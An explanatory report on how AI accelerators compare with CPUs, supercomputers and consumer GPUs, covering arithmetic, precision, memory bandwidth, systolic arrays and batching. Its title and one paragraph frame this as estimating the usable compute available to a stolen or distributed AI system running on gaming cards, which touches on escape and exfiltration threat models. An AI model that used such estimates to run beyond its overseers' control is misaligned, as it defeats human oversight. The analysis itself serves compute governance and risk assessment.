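# How much faster are purpose-built AI chips than supercomputers and ordinary computers, and how much computing power could a stolen or distributed AI system use?

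## What is an AI accelerator, and what counts as general hardware?

An AI accelerator is a chip designed mainly to do the arithmetic of neural networks fast. Chatbots, image generators and other large AI systems run on these chips, usually thousands of them together in a data centre. Examples include Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips, Google's TPU (Tensor Processing Unit) and Amazon's Trainium. The five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI accelerators by late 2025, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* by the research organisation Epoch AI. IEEE's *Ai Accelerators* dates the category to the early 2010s, when researchers found that graphics chips cut the time needed to train image-recognition networks from weeks to days.

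Purpose-built AI chips are faster than ordinary computers at AI work, but how much faster depends on which ordinary computer they are compared with and how performance is measured.

### The arithmetic inside a neural network

A neural network holds millions or billions of adjustable numbers, its weights, in rectangular grids called matrices. Text enters as tokens (words or pieces of words), with a list of numbers standing for each token, and the computer multiplies those lists by one weight matrix after another. Here is a toy case with two tokens of three numbers each and a weight matrix of three rows and two columns:

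```
tokens        weights      outputs

1  2  3        2  0         4  9
0  1  4   ×    1  3    =    1  7
               0  1
```

The 9 in the top right comes from the first token's row and the second column of weights: 1×0 + 2×3 + 3×1. Each of the four outputs takes three multiplications and three additions (counting the addition of the first product to a running total of zero), so the full matrix product takes 24 operations. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021) gives the general formula of 2mkn operations for multiplying an m×k matrix by a k×n matrix.

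In the toy case, no output depends on any other, so a chip with enough arithmetic units can compute all four at once. The calculation also uses every weight twice, once per token, so the chip can fetch each weight from memory once and use it for both tokens.

Multiplying 1,000 tokens by a weight matrix of realistic size, 4,096×4,096, takes about 34 billion operations, and a large model contains hundreds of such matrices. Nearly all of the model's arithmetic is this kind of multiplication. *Data Movement Is All You Need* (2020) found that it made up 99.80% of the arithmetic in one layer of BERT, an early Google language model, but only 61% of the running time. The remaining time went to steps that do almost no arithmetic but move a lot of data. Those percentages are old, but *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (2024) likewise attributes the great majority of a modern language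 model's training computation to multiplications by weight matrices.

Training adjusts a model's weights using data, and inference runs the finished model to produce output. Training takes roughly three times as much arithmetic per token as inference, because for every matrix multiplication on the way forward through the network, the computer does two more on the way back to work out how each weight should change.

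### CPUs, GPUs and custom chips

The CPU, or central processing unit, is the general-purpose processor in every computer. It has a small number of complex cores, each good at working through an unpredictable sequence of instructions. The GPU, or graphics processing unit, was originally designed to draw images, which requires doing the same simple calculation for thousands of pixels at once. ByteByteGo's *Why AI Needs GPUs and TPUs* compares the 16 to 64 cores of a modern CPU with the nearly 17,000 simpler, slower cores of Nvidia's H100, a data-centre GPU released in 2022. GPUs also suit matrix multiplication because it consists of many simple calculations that can be done at the same time.

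A custom chip, or ASIC (application-specific integrated circuit), is designed for one class of work. In AI the term mostly refers to chips that a company designs for its own data centres, as Google does with the TPU. These chips leave out circuitry that neural networks don't need, which saves energy and space.

The distinction between AI accelerators and general hardware used to be clear, but it mostly no longer is. Nvidia first put Tensor Cores into a GPU in 2017 (Peake, *AI Chip Architectures*). A Tensor Core multiplies small blocks of matrices in a single operation, so it is specialised AI hardware inside a programmable chip. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* estimates, from limited data ending in 2023, that 16-bit arithmetic on these units runs about ten times as fast as ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. A modern data-centre GPU therefore gets most of its AI speed from specialised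 hardware.

Some custom chips are programmable. Lecture slides from Stanford CS149 (2025), a course on parallel computing, put Google's TPU in a separate class from ASICs because programmers can program it within a limited domain but cannot reprogram a true ASIC. The industry still calls the TPU an ASIC.

Data-centre GPUs can still do a somewhat wider range of work than custom chips. The same Nvidia chip can train a language model, serve it to users, render graphics and run a physics simulation. Jalapeño, which OpenAI unveiled in June 2026, runs inference and does not train models (Tom's Hardware, *OpenAI’s 700W Jalapeño ASIC outpaces 1,400W Nvidia flagship GPU*). Still, it makes most sense to count both kinds of chip as AI accelerators and to reserve "general hardware" for other machines.

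### Three meanings of "general hardware"

One candidate for general hardware is the CPU server, the standard machine that runs websites and databases. CPUs are so much slower for large AI models that Epoch AI's *Machine learning hardware*, a dataset of more than 170 chips, leaves them out.

Another is the scientific supercomputer, which simulates things like weather or nuclear physics. Many of the largest now use accelerators. El Capitan, a US government supercomputer, contains about 44,500 of AMD's MI300A accelerators, according to Epoch AI's published methodology for its chip-sales data. Epoch describes the MI300A as designed more for scientific computing than for AI, but it belongs to the same family as AMD's MI300X, which competes with the H100. Comparing the speed of AI chips and supercomputers therefore often means comparing two sets of accelerators tuned for different arithmetic.

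Consumer devices are hard to classify because a gaming PC contains a GPU. Codesota's *Silicon, priced honestly* (2026) lists Nvidia's RTX 5090 gaming card at 209.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second, with 32 GB of memory. The reference table in *Hardware Assumptions and Units* lists the H100 at about 989 trillion, with 80 GB. The H100 is therefore about five times as fast, a much smaller gap than the one between an H100 and a phone or an office laptop. Epoch leaves consumer hardware out of its count of AI chips, partly because close to 90% of Nvidia's revenue in recent years has come from data centres. That is a good reason to omit gaming cards from a market count, but a weaker one when estimating how much computing power someone without a data centre could obtain.

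### What the speed figures measure

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, meaning one addition or multiplication on numbers that can have a fractional part. FLOP/s is how many of them a machine does each second. People write "FLOPS" for both, which can be confusing. This section uses FLOP for the total operations in a training run and FLOP/s for the speed of a chip. *Transformative AI and Compute* explains that a "petaflop/s-day" is also a quantity, equal to a thousand trillion operations per second for a day, or about 8.6×10¹⁹ FLOP.

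A FLOP/s figure means little without its precision, the number of bits that store each number. FP64 uses 64 bits, FP16 uses 16, and so on down to FP4. Fewer bits mean coarser rounding, less storage and faster arithmetic. As a rough rule, halving the bits doubles a chip's throughput, according to Epoch's overview. The H100, for example, goes from 989 trillion operations per second at 16 bits to 1,979 trillion at 8. Neural networks tolerate coarse rounding surprisingly well, and AI developers have gone from 32 bits to 8 or even 4, but many scientific simulations need more precision than that.

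Datasheets give peak performance, which is what a chip would do if every arithmetic unit were busy all the time. Achieved performance is what it does on a real workload, and utilisation is achieved performance divided by peak performance. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) assumes 40% utilisation for large training runs. Utilisation can be far lower, mainly because of limited memory bandwidth, the number of bytes per second that a chip can read from its own memory.

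The 4,096×4,096 matrix takes up about 34 megabytes at 16 bits per number. The H100 reads 3.35 terabytes per second from memory, so fetching the matrix takes 10 microseconds. The arithmetic for 1,000 tokens takes 34 microseconds at peak speed, so the chip can fetch the next matrix while it works on this one, and the arithmetic units stay busy. With a single token, the fetch still takes 10 microseconds but the arithmetic takes only 0.034, so the arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time.

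Engineers call the general version of this calculation the roofline model. In the notation of Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, the throughput a chip can reach is at most

min(P_peak, B × I)

where P_peak is the peak arithmetic rate, B is the memory bandwidth and I is the number of operations the workload does per byte it reads. For the H100 at 16 bits the two limits cross at about 295 operations per byte. Training sits comfortably above that line, and so does prefill, the stage of inference in which the model takes in a whole prompt at once. Decode, the stage in which it writes its answer one token at a time, falls far below. Companies that serve many users get around some of this by running many people's tokens through each weight matrix together, though the chip still has to read a separate record of each user's conversation. A person running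 a model alone has no crowd of users to share the fetches with.

Some models are also too large for one chip's memory. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 GB at 16 bits, which is more than one H100 holds. The owner then has to split it across several chips, which pass intermediate results to each other over an interconnect. These links are much slower than a chip's own memory. According to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026), Jalapeño reads its memory at 15.4 terabytes per second, but exchanges data at 0.6 terabytes per second with the other 127 chips in its rack and at 0.2 terabytes per second with the rest of its 2,048-chip pod. A pod is a large group of accelerators joined by an interconnect fast enough for them to work as one machine.

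### The H100-equivalent

Analysts often convert different chips into one unit to compare them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* uses the H100-equivalent, which is a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations divided by the H100's. Google's seventh-generation TPU has about 2.3 times the H100's peak rate, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Dean used a slightly different measure, total processing performance, which is the peak rate multiplied by the number of bits per operation.

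The two definitions usually agree because chips usually follow the halving rule. When a chip doesn't, its rating depends on which precision is used. Epoch rates the Siyuan 590, a chip from the Chinese company Cambricon, at 0.26 of an H100, based on a reported 512 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Other reports give 345 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which would make it 0.35. Epoch treats all the public figures for this chip as uncertain. Measuring in 8-bit operations also leaves out the fast 4-bit (FP4) arithmetic that Nvidia added to its GPUs with the Blackwell generation.

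Epoch calls the H100-equivalent an imperfect proxy based on paper specifications. It omits memory, for example. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China*, from the US think tank IFP, explains that the H200, Nvidia's update of the H100, has the same processing performance as the original, so each counts as exactly one H100-equivalent. But the H200 has 141 GB of memory to the H100's 80 and reads it at 4.8 terabytes per second instead of 3.35, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*, and it is the better chip for inference. The unit also omits interconnect, so a thousand H100s in a thousand separate buildings still count as a thousand H100-equivalents.

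Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, proposed an index for Epoch that also accounts for memory and the links between chips. It estimates how many requests a chip could serve at once when an AI agent works with a very long context, 262,000 tokens in the reference case. According to the Russian-language report *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), one GB300, the chip in a recent Blackwell system, is worth eight H200s on this index, a far larger advantage than it has in peak 8-bit arithmetic. Across all the AI chips sold, capacity for this work grew 4.6-fold between mid-2025 and mid-2026, while capacity for peak 8-bit operations grew 2.6-fold.

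The index is also only an estimate, though. When Epoch checked it against a real AI model, Kimi K3, the GB300 delivered about half the predicted throughput. H100-equivalents look adequate for counting the world's stock of chips or for training, but for long-context inference they can be off by a factor of several.

### Three comparisons that people confuse

Claims about AI computing power tend to mix up three different comparisons. The simplest is between two individual chips. The factor of five above, for example, compares one H100 with one gaming card at the same precision.

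Comparisons between whole machines also depend on the number of chips and the interconnect, and these are the comparisons in which people most often overlook numerical precision. OpenAI's 2,048-chip pod has a peak of 27 exaFLOP/s (27 billion billion operations per second) at 4 bits. The standard supercomputer ranking requires 64-bit arithmetic, so comparing the pod's peak with a supercomputer's ranked speed gives very little indication of which machine is faster.

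For a stolen or distributed AI system, the most important comparison is between usable and nominal computing power. Five RTX 5090s nominally match the computing power of one H100 and have twice its memory in total. This comparison is a fair guide if five people each run a small model that fits on one card. But a single 70 GB model must be split across at least three cards, which exchange data for every token, so performance depends on the connections between them. The arrangement matters even for identical chips. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* describes how Nvidia assigns prefill and decode to separate groups of GPUs, which raises utilisation without changing peak FLOP/s.

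The nominal figure can also understate a chip's performance. Jalapeño's 4-bit peak is 13.4 thousand trillion operations per second, against 15 thousand trillion for Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra, yet OpenAI reports response times 1.7 to 3.6 times shorter than on Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 systems. Those are OpenAI's own benchmarks, and most of them leave out multi-token prediction, a speed-up that Nvidia's customers commonly use.

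## Why does a specialised chip do more arithmetic per watt and per dollar?

AI accelerators use the same kinds of transistors as CPUs. They do more arithmetic per watt and per dollar because their designers give more of the chip's area and power to arithmetic, and less to scheduling instructions and moving data.

Power use limits a chip's speed as well as adding to the electricity bill, because the electricity a chip uses turns into heat that the cooling has to remove. A chip limited to 700 watts, about what an H100 draws, can do 1,000 trillion operations per second only if each takes an average of 0.7 picojoules (pJ, trillionths of a joule) or less, including all overheads. At 70 pJ per operation, it can do at most 10 trillion per second.

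### Why general processors stopped getting much faster

For decades there was little point in designing a special chip for most jobs, because ordinary chips improved so quickly. *A New Golden Age for Computer Architecture* (Hennessy and Patterson, 2019) puts the growth in CPU performance at about 52% a year at its fastest, from the mid-1980s to the early 2000s, and at about 3% a year by the end of its data. A special chip might take three years to design. At 52% a year, CPUs become 3.5 times as fast in that time, so the chip loses much of its lead before anyone can use it, whereas at 3% a year they become only 9% faster.

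Two trends had driven the growth. The first was Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The doubling slowed, and by 2018 chips were about 15 times behind the law's prediction. The second trend, Dennard scaling, mattered more for power. As transistors shrank, each one used less power, so a square millimetre of silicon gave off about the same heat however many transistors it held. This scaling began to fail around 2007 and had almost stopped by 2012. Since then, running more transistors at once has produced more heat, and processors sometimes have to slow down or switch off some cores to stay cool.

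CPU designers had also been using their extra transistors in ways that waste energy. A modern core starts new instructions long before it has finished the old ones. In Hennessy and Patterson's example, it has up to 60 in progress at once, and about 15 of those are branches, where the program takes one of two paths depending on a result that isn't ready yet. The core guesses the path and starts work on it, then throws that work away if the guess was wrong. To waste no more than 10% of its work, it has to guess each branch correctly 99.3% of the time, and few ordinary programs have branches that predictable. On a set of standard test programs, an Intel Core i7 threw away 19% of its instructions on average.

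Adding more cores doesn't solve this. If steps that must run one after another take up 1% of a program's running time on one core, 64 cores make it less than 40 times as fast, and the idle cores still draw power.

Neural networks need almost none of this machinery. A matrix multiplication has no branches that depend on the data, and a programmer can list every memory read in order before the program starts.

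### The energy of one multiplication

The figures engineers still quote on this subject come from *Computing's Energy Problem (and what we can do about it)* (Horowitz, 2014). They describe chips made with a 45-nanometre process, which is several generations old, so the ratios between them matter more than the absolute values.

| Operation, 45 nm process | Energy (pJ) |
|---|---|
| Adding two 8-bit integers | 0.03 |
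| One floating-point operation, depending on type and precision | 0.4–3.7 |
| Reading from a cache on the chip, depending on its size | 10–100 |
| Running one simple CPU instruction, such as an addition | about 70 |
| Reading 64 bits from DRAM, the main memory outside the processor | 1,300–2,600 |

A CPU uses 70 picojoules (pJ) to carry out an addition instruction. About 25 pJ goes to fetching the instruction and 6 pJ to reading the numbers from registers, the small stores next to the arithmetic units. Most of the rest goes to control. The addition itself takes less than 1 pJ, so about 99% of the energy goes to something other than arithmetic.

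One remedy is to do more arithmetic per instruction. CPUs do this to some extent with SIMD (single instruction, multiple data) instructions, which apply one operation to several numbers at once. Hennessy and Patterson describe a matrix multiplication, originally written in Python, that ran more than 62,000 times as fast on the same kind of processor after programmers fully optimised it. SIMD instructions contributed a factor of about nine. Most of the gain came from a faster programming language, the use of all the cores and a better memory layout. A comparison between an AI chip and a CPU therefore depends partly on how well the CPU's program was written.

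Tensor Cores reduce the overhead further. On Nvidia's first GPU to have them, a single instruction did 128 floating-point operations. If each operation takes about 1 pJ and the instruction still carries 70 pJ of overhead, the overhead falls from 99% of the energy to about 35%. This is a rough calculation with old figures, but it may explain why GPUs have stayed competitive with custom chips. A custom chip that removed the remaining overhead completely would save at most about a third of the energy used for the multiplication itself.

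At 45 nm, fetching a 16-bit number from DRAM took 325 to 650 pJ, hundreds of times the energy of multiplying it. That figure divides the energy of a 64-bit read among the four numbers it brings in. *Dark Memory and Accelerator-Rich System Optimization in the Dark Silicon Era* (2016) concluded that DRAM will dominate memory energy unless on-chip memory satisfies more than 99% of a processor's memory accesses.

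CPUs rely on caches, which automatically keep copies of recently used data in case the program needs it again. Caches work well for unpredictable programs, but they often use about half of the processor's energy. The TPU doesn't rely on them. The order of its reads is known in advance, so the compiler (the software that translates a program into instructions for the chip) can schedule each block of data to arrive in on-chip memory shortly before the arithmetic units need it.

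Newer manufacturing has not closed the gap in energy use between arithmetic and memory. *Exstill* (2026), a paper that promotes its own chip design, reports that the energy used for arithmetic fell by a factor of 2.1 to 4.3 between the 45 nm and 7 nm processes. The energy used by small on-chip memories fell by a factor of only 1.3 to 2.4, and the energy used to drive a signal along a wire fell by a factor of less than 2.

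In two later estimates, fetching a number from DRAM takes about 500 times as much energy as one operation on it, although the absolute figures differ. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023) gives about 0.15 pJ for a 16-bit floating-point operation and 5 pJ for each bit read from DRAM. *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation* (2026) gives 1.31 pJ for a 32-bit operation at 7 nm and about 20 pJ per bit for DDR5, the memory in current servers.

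### A systolic array, cycle by cycle

An efficient chip therefore has to use each number many times after reading it. Google's TPUs do this with a systolic array, a grid of simple cells that pass numbers to their neighbours every clock cycle. Computer scientists proposed the idea in the 1970s, but mainstream chip designers then largely forgot it, according to Jouppi (2025), one of the TPU's lead designers, in the talk *Architectures for the AI Era*.

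Here is a multiplication small enough to follow by hand, with two tokens of two numbers each:

```
tokens      weights     outputs

1  2        5  6        19  22
3  4   ×    7  8   =    43  50
```

The array for this job has four cells in the same layout as the weights, and each cell holds one weight throughout. Each token's first number enters the top row from the left, and its second number enters the bottom row from the left one cycle later. In every cycle, a cell multiplies the number arriving from its left by its weight and adds whatever arrives from above. It then passes the sum down and the original number to the right.

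| Cycle | Cell 5 (top left) | Cell 6 (top right) | Cell 7 (bottom left) | Cell 8 (bottom right) | Finished outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1×5 = 5 | | | | |
| 2 | 3×5 = 15 | 1×6 = 6 | 2×7 + 5 = 19 | | 19 |
| 3 | | 3×6 = 18 | 4×7 + 15 = 43 | 2×8 + 6 = 22 | 43, 22 |
| 4 | | | | 4×8 + 18 = 50 | 50 |

In cycle 1, the top-left cell multiplies the first token's 1 by the weight 5. In cycle 2, the 1 moves right and is multiplied by the weight 6, while the product from cycle 1, also 5, moves down to the bottom-left cell, which adds it to 2×7 to complete the first output. After four cycles, all four outputs have left the bottom of the array.

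The array did eight multiplications and read each of the four weights and four token values from memory once, for a total of eight reads. A processor that fetched both numbers from memory for every multiplication would have made 16 reads, and would also have had to store the partial sums and read them back.

The saving is only a factor of two here because the array is two cells wide. In an array of 256×256 cells, each number entering from the left is used in 256 multiplications. Jouppi estimates that an array of this size increases reuse more than 100-fold and cuts the energy overhead per operation more than 10-fold. The cells contain little more than a multiplier, an adder and storage for a few numbers. They need no complex control, and the wires between them are very short. The first array in Google's TPU v2 had 128×128 cells and did 32,768 operations per cycle.

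An array also takes time to fill and drain. Passing T tokens through an n×n array takes T + 2n − 2 cycles. For 1,000 tokens and 256×256 cells that is 1,510 cycles, so the cells are busy about two thirds of the time. The chip can raise that share by starting the next multiplication while the previous one drains. A single token takes 511 cycles, and each cell does useful work in only one of them. The chip also has to load all 65,536 weights for that token and uses each one only once.

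Tensor Cores divide the work into smaller blocks, but they save energy for the same reason.

### Why low precision is so cheap

Each multiplier can also be much smaller if it handles shorter numbers. Binary multiplication works like long multiplication, with every digit of one number multiplied by every digit of the other. Two n-bit numbers therefore need n² one-bit products, plus adders to combine them. Halving the length of the numbers cuts this part of the circuit to about a quarter, which reduces its area and energy use.

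Floating-point numbers benefit even more, because only some of their bits go through the multiplier. A floating-point number has a fraction, which holds its digits, and an exponent, which sets its size, like the 6.02 and the 23 in 6.02×10²³. To multiply two of them, the circuit multiplies their fractions but only adds their exponents, which takes little circuitry. The standard 32-bit format (FP32) has 23 fraction bits and an implied leading 1, so its multiplier forms 24² = 576 one-bit products. FP16 has 10 fraction bits and the same implied 1, so it needs only 11² = 121.

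Google's engineers split the bits differently for TPU v2. Their format, BF16, uses 8 bits for the exponent and 7 for the fraction, which reduces the number of products to 64. That is a ninth as many as FP32 needs with twice the bits, and about half as many as FP16 needs with the same number of bits. BF16 covers the same range of sizes as FP32, but is accurate to only two or three significant digits.

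The format began as a way to save storage in Google's software, which kept only the first 16 bits of 32-bit numbers. Jouppi recounts that the team realised it could feed these shortened numbers into smaller multipliers, keep every bit of each product and add the products in FP32. The results were identical to what the software already produced. Ordinary FP16 would not have worked as well, because its exponent has only 5 bits and some of the numbers in training would have fallen outside its range. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) explains that range matters more than precision for neural networks, and notes that many later formats have followed this choice.

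Halving the number of bits usually only doubles a chip's peak speed, even though multipliers shrink with the square of the number of bits. This is probably because other parts shrink more slowly. Wires and registers shrink in proportion to the number of bits, and the adders that accumulate the total barely shrink if they stay at 32 bits.

Low precision also accounts for part of the progress that chip makers report. Google's figures show peak performance per watt rising 5.6-fold from TPU v5p (2023) to the Ironwood TPU (2025). But Ironwood runs 8-bit arithmetic twice as fast as 16-bit, while v5p runs both at the same speed, so the improvement at 16 bits is about 2.8-fold.

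Developers can only round so far. Some methods compress a finished model's weights to three or four bits with little loss of accuracy. The intermediate results are harder to shorten. Patel and Singh describe how, in models with more than about 6.7 billion weights, a few of these results are often around 100 times larger than the rest. A coarse scale wide enough to include those outliers rounds most of the other values to nearly zero. Developers therefore give separate groups of numbers their own scales, or shift the difficulty from the intermediate results to the weights, and chips need hardware that supports this.

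### From energy to dollars

A chip's manufacturing cost depends heavily on its area, so much of the argument about energy also applies to money. Control logic took up about 2% of the first TPU, while the matrix unit and the buffer that feeds it took up more than half. A CPU has to use far more of its area for caches, branch prediction and instruction scheduling.

Owners also pay for electricity and cooling over the chip's lifetime. With these costs included, Jouppi says the first TPU gave more than 10 times the performance per dollar of the alternatives at the time. That is Google's own figure and covers only inference on the models Google was running then.

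The chip that does the most arithmetic per dollar may not do the most per watt. Jouppi and colleagues say that chip designers now care more about performance per watt than performance per dollar, because it has become hard to get enough electricity for new data centres. A company that can't get more power can only do more computing by using more efficient chips, even if less efficient ones are cheap.

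### When the arithmetic units have nothing to do

These savings help only if numbers reach the arithmetic units quickly enough. Under the roofline model, an H100 must do about 295 floating-point operations per byte it reads from memory to run at full speed, which is its 16-bit peak divided by its memory bandwidth. Generating text for one user involves only about one operation per byte, because the chip uses each two-byte weight for one multiplication and one addition. The H100 can read 3.35 trillion bytes per second, so it can then do at most 3.35 trillion operations per second, or 0.3% of its peak. Memory bandwidth sets this limit, so doubling the number of Tensor Cores would not raise it.

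When someone runs a model alone and memory is the bottleneck, the speed ratio between two chips is roughly the ratio of their memory bandwidths, and the difference in their FLOP/s hardly matters. An AI accelerator is still faster than an ordinary computer because it has much faster memory, but its advantage is smaller than the difference in their rated FLOP/s.

The gap between arithmetic and memory has also grown over time. The first four columns here are from Jouppi and colleagues, and the last is the third divided by the fourth.

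| TPU | Year | Peak 16-bit speed (trillion FLOP/s) | Memory bandwidth (trillion bytes/s) | FLOPs per byte for full speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v2 | 2017 | 46 | 0.7 | 66 |
| v3 | 2018 | 123 | 0.9 | 137 |
| v4 | 2021 | 275 | 1.2 | 229 |
| v5p | 2023 | 459 | 2.8 | 166 |
| Ironwood | 2025 | 2,307 | 7.3 | 316 |

Arithmetic became 50 times as fast in eight years, while memory became about 10 times as fast. Even that memory speedup required high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of DRAM chips placed right next to the processor. Standard DRAM had been a bottleneck in the first TPU, and the switch to HBM in TPU v2 raised the bandwidth 30-fold. The ratio of arithmetic speed to memory bandwidth didn't rise with every version. It fell in v5p, because Google more than doubled the bandwidth but increased arithmetic speed by only two thirds.

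### Serving many users at once

The usual remedy is batching, which means running many users' tokens through each weight matrix together. With 16-bit weights, the chip then does about as many FLOPs per byte as there are users. An H100 reaches 2.7% of its peak with 8 users, 11% with 32 and 43% with 128. At about 295 users, arithmetic becomes the bottleneck. Until then, each extra user adds almost no time, because reading the weights takes equally long however many users share them.

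That calculation counts only the weights and leaves out the key-value cache, which holds a separate record of each user's conversation. Patel and Singh calculate that for Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, a conversation of about 4,000 tokens needs 0.54 GB of cache, in addition to the 16 GB of weights that all conversations share. An H100 with 80 GB of memory therefore has room for at most 119 such conversations.

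The chip has to read all 80 GB to produce one token for each user, which takes 24 milliseconds. It does about 18 billion operations per user in that time, including those on the cache, so it runs at about 9% of its peak. Adding memory to serve more users would barely help, because each additional user adds 0.54 GB of reading and 18 billion operations, or about 34 FLOPs per byte. Even with an unlimited number of users, the chip would run at 11% of its peak.

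The same H100 can reach far less of its peak when conversations are longer. At 500 tokens, it has room for more than 900 users and could reach about two thirds of its peak. At 128,000 tokens, which is longer than the original Llama 3 accepts, it has room for three users and could reach little more than 1% of its peak. These are upper limits because they include only the time for memory reads and arithmetic.

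Batching is therefore an excellent remedy for short conversations and a poor one for AI agents that work through very long documents or histories.

Developers have redesigned their models to shrink the cache. In the original design, a language model processes earlier text through dozens of parallel "attention heads", each with its own part of the cache. In Llama 3 8B, each group of heads shares one part. Its cache is about a quarter the size of the one in the earlier, slightly smaller Llama 2 7B, which has no such sharing and needs 2.1 GB for a 4,000-token conversation. The Chinese company DeepSeek compresses the cache to roughly a tenth of its size in the original design. Patel and Singh think hardware drove all these changes, since each one makes the model more complicated in return for fewer memory reads.

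A chip's only user can still batch to a limited extent. In speculative decoding, a method that needs little computation predicts the next few tokens, and the large model checks all the predictions in one pass. Peake explains that this turns several separate steps into one larger multiplication. If the model checks eight predictions at a time, it does about eight times as many operations per byte, but it runs less than eight times as fast because it discards everything after the first wrong prediction.

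Shorter weights also speed up text generation for a single user. Storing weights in 4 bits instead of 16 means the chip reads a quarter of the bytes for every token, so the model can generate text up to four times as fast. This works even on a chip with no 4-bit arithmetic units, as long as the chip can convert the weights quickly enough.

### What specialisation gives up

High-precision arithmetic is the most predictable thing that AI chips give up. An FP64 (64-bit) multiplier has to form about 2,800 one-bit products, compared with 64 for a BF16 (16-bit) multiplier, so dozens of BF16 multipliers could fit in the area of one FP64 multiplier. Having few FP64 units hurts scientific simulations much more than neural networks, so designers of AI chips have little reason to include many.

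All the cells of a systolic array do the same thing at the same time, so the array is poorly suited to programs that branch often. Even in matrix multiplication, it can waste capacity if the matrix doesn't fit the array's dimensions. A weight matrix with 300 rows needs two passes through an array with 256 rows, and the second pass uses only 44 of them.

Models that contain many zeros have the same problem. A chip can easily skip zeros that follow a fixed pattern, such as two in every four weights, and Nvidia's GPUs support this. Skipping zeros in arbitrary places could in theory save more, but finding them requires scattered memory reads, which the hardware handles badly.

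Intel's Itanium processor packed several operations into each long instruction and relied on the compiler to find operations that could run together. It did well on regular numerical programs but poorly on ordinary ones, whose branches and memory accesses the compiler couldn't predict. The TPU uses a version of the same idea, with 322-bit instructions in TPU v2, and it works well there because neural networks are so predictable. Google can also change the instructions in every generation and recompile its programs, while a CPU maker has to keep old software running.

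AI systems still do some irregular work that needs other hardware. Every four Ironwood chips share a server with an ordinary CPU, so a full pod of 9,216 TPUs includes 2,304 of these servers. Google also put units called SparseCores on the TPU to look up scattered entries in the large tables that recommendation systems use. The SparseCores take up only about 5% of the chip's area and power.

The most serious risk is that AI developers might adopt algorithms that don't suit the chip. Designing, manufacturing and installing an accelerator takes two to three years, and owners want to use it for several more. Sceptics warned early on that Google's chips would become outdated for this reason.

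The TPU's basic design has stayed the same through a very large change in the neural networks it runs. In 2016, simple networks called multilayer perceptrons made up 61% of Google's neural-network workload. TPU v2 was in use by May 2017, before the paper that introduced the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was published. Transformers made up 21% of the workload by early 2019 and 74% by 2026, by which time recurrent networks, once a major type, had practically disappeared. Jouppi and colleagues report that the block diagram of TPU v2 still describes every training TPU through Ironwood, and that later generations mostly have more and larger versions of the same parts.

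This is good evidence that a specialised chip can stay useful after the models it was designed for are replaced, but it comes from the chip's designers, who also acknowledge that not every accelerator has lasted as well. The change in models also affected the TPU less than it might seem. Multilayer perceptrons and Transformers both consist mostly of large matrix multiplications, so the operation Google had specialised in became no less important. The units that handle everything except matrix multiplication did become more general, as did the SparseCores, which proved useful for passing data between chips when Transformers displaced recommendation systems.

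Researchers also tend to develop ideas that run well on the hardware they have. They have shrunk the key-value cache, for example, and the Transformer suits parallel chips far better than the recurrent networks it replaced, which must process text one step at a time. A method that relied on branching or scattered memory reads would need a large theoretical advantage to compete in practice, because the chips available at first would run it slowly. That makes existing accelerators safer investments than the pace of AI research would suggest, as long as the best methods still consist mainly of matrix multiplication.

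## How large is the measured gap between AI chips and general chips?

In a 2017 study, Google found that its first TPU ran one application 71 times as fast as a CPU of the same age, but another only 1.2 times as fast. The study is still one of the most detailed comparisons of an AI chip with general chips. Since then, custom chips have lost most of their speed lead over GPUs, while both have pulled further ahead of CPUs in peak arithmetic speed.

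### Google's test of the first TPU

*In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) compared Google's TPU with an 18-core Intel Haswell server CPU and Nvidia's K80 GPU, both also used in Google's data centres. All three were available in 2015, when Google started using the TPU. The TPU could only run trained models, mostly with 8-bit whole numbers, and had a peak of 92 trillion operations per second. The CPU had a peak of 1.3 trillion floating-point operations per second, and each of the K80 card's two chips had a peak of 2.8 trillion at the settings Google used.

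The engineers tested six applications, which accounted for 95% of the neural-network inference in Google's data centres. Two were multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), two were LSTMs (the most popular type of recurrent network), and two were convolutional networks (CNNs), which apply the same weights at many positions in an image or on a game board. One of the six was part of Google's translation system, and another was AlphaGo, the program that beat a human champion at Go. They had between 5 million and 100 million weights, which is tiny by today's standards.

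| Application | Multiplications per weight read | TPU's achieved speed (trillion operations/s) | TPU speed relative to CPU | TPU speed relative to one K80 chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP0 | 200 | 12.3 | 41.0 | 16.7 |
| MLP1 | 168 | 9.7 | 18.5 | 60.0 |
| LSTM0 | 64 | 3.7 | 3.5 | 8.0 |
| LSTM1 | 96 | 2.8 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| CNN0 | 2,888 | 86.0 | 40.3 | 25.4 |
| CNN1 | 1,750 | 14.1 | 71.0 | 26.3 |

Google's headline claim was that the TPU was 15 to 30 times as fast as the CPU or GPU. That range comes from two kinds of average, which leave out most of the variation in the table. The geometric mean, which gives every application equal weight, was 14.5 times the CPU's speed and 13.2 times the GPU's. The average weighted by how much Google used each application was 29.2 times the CPU's speed and 15.3 times the GPU's, so the "30" applies only to the CPU.

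The GPU, a K80 chip, was only 1.1 and 1.9 times as fast as the CPU on the same two averages, and it was slower than the CPU on MLP1 and LSTM0.

### Why memory held back four of the six applications

The TPU read its weights from memory at 34 gigabytes per second, slower than the CPU (51) or the K80 chip (160). To keep all its multipliers busy at that rate, it had to use each weight about 1,350 times per read.

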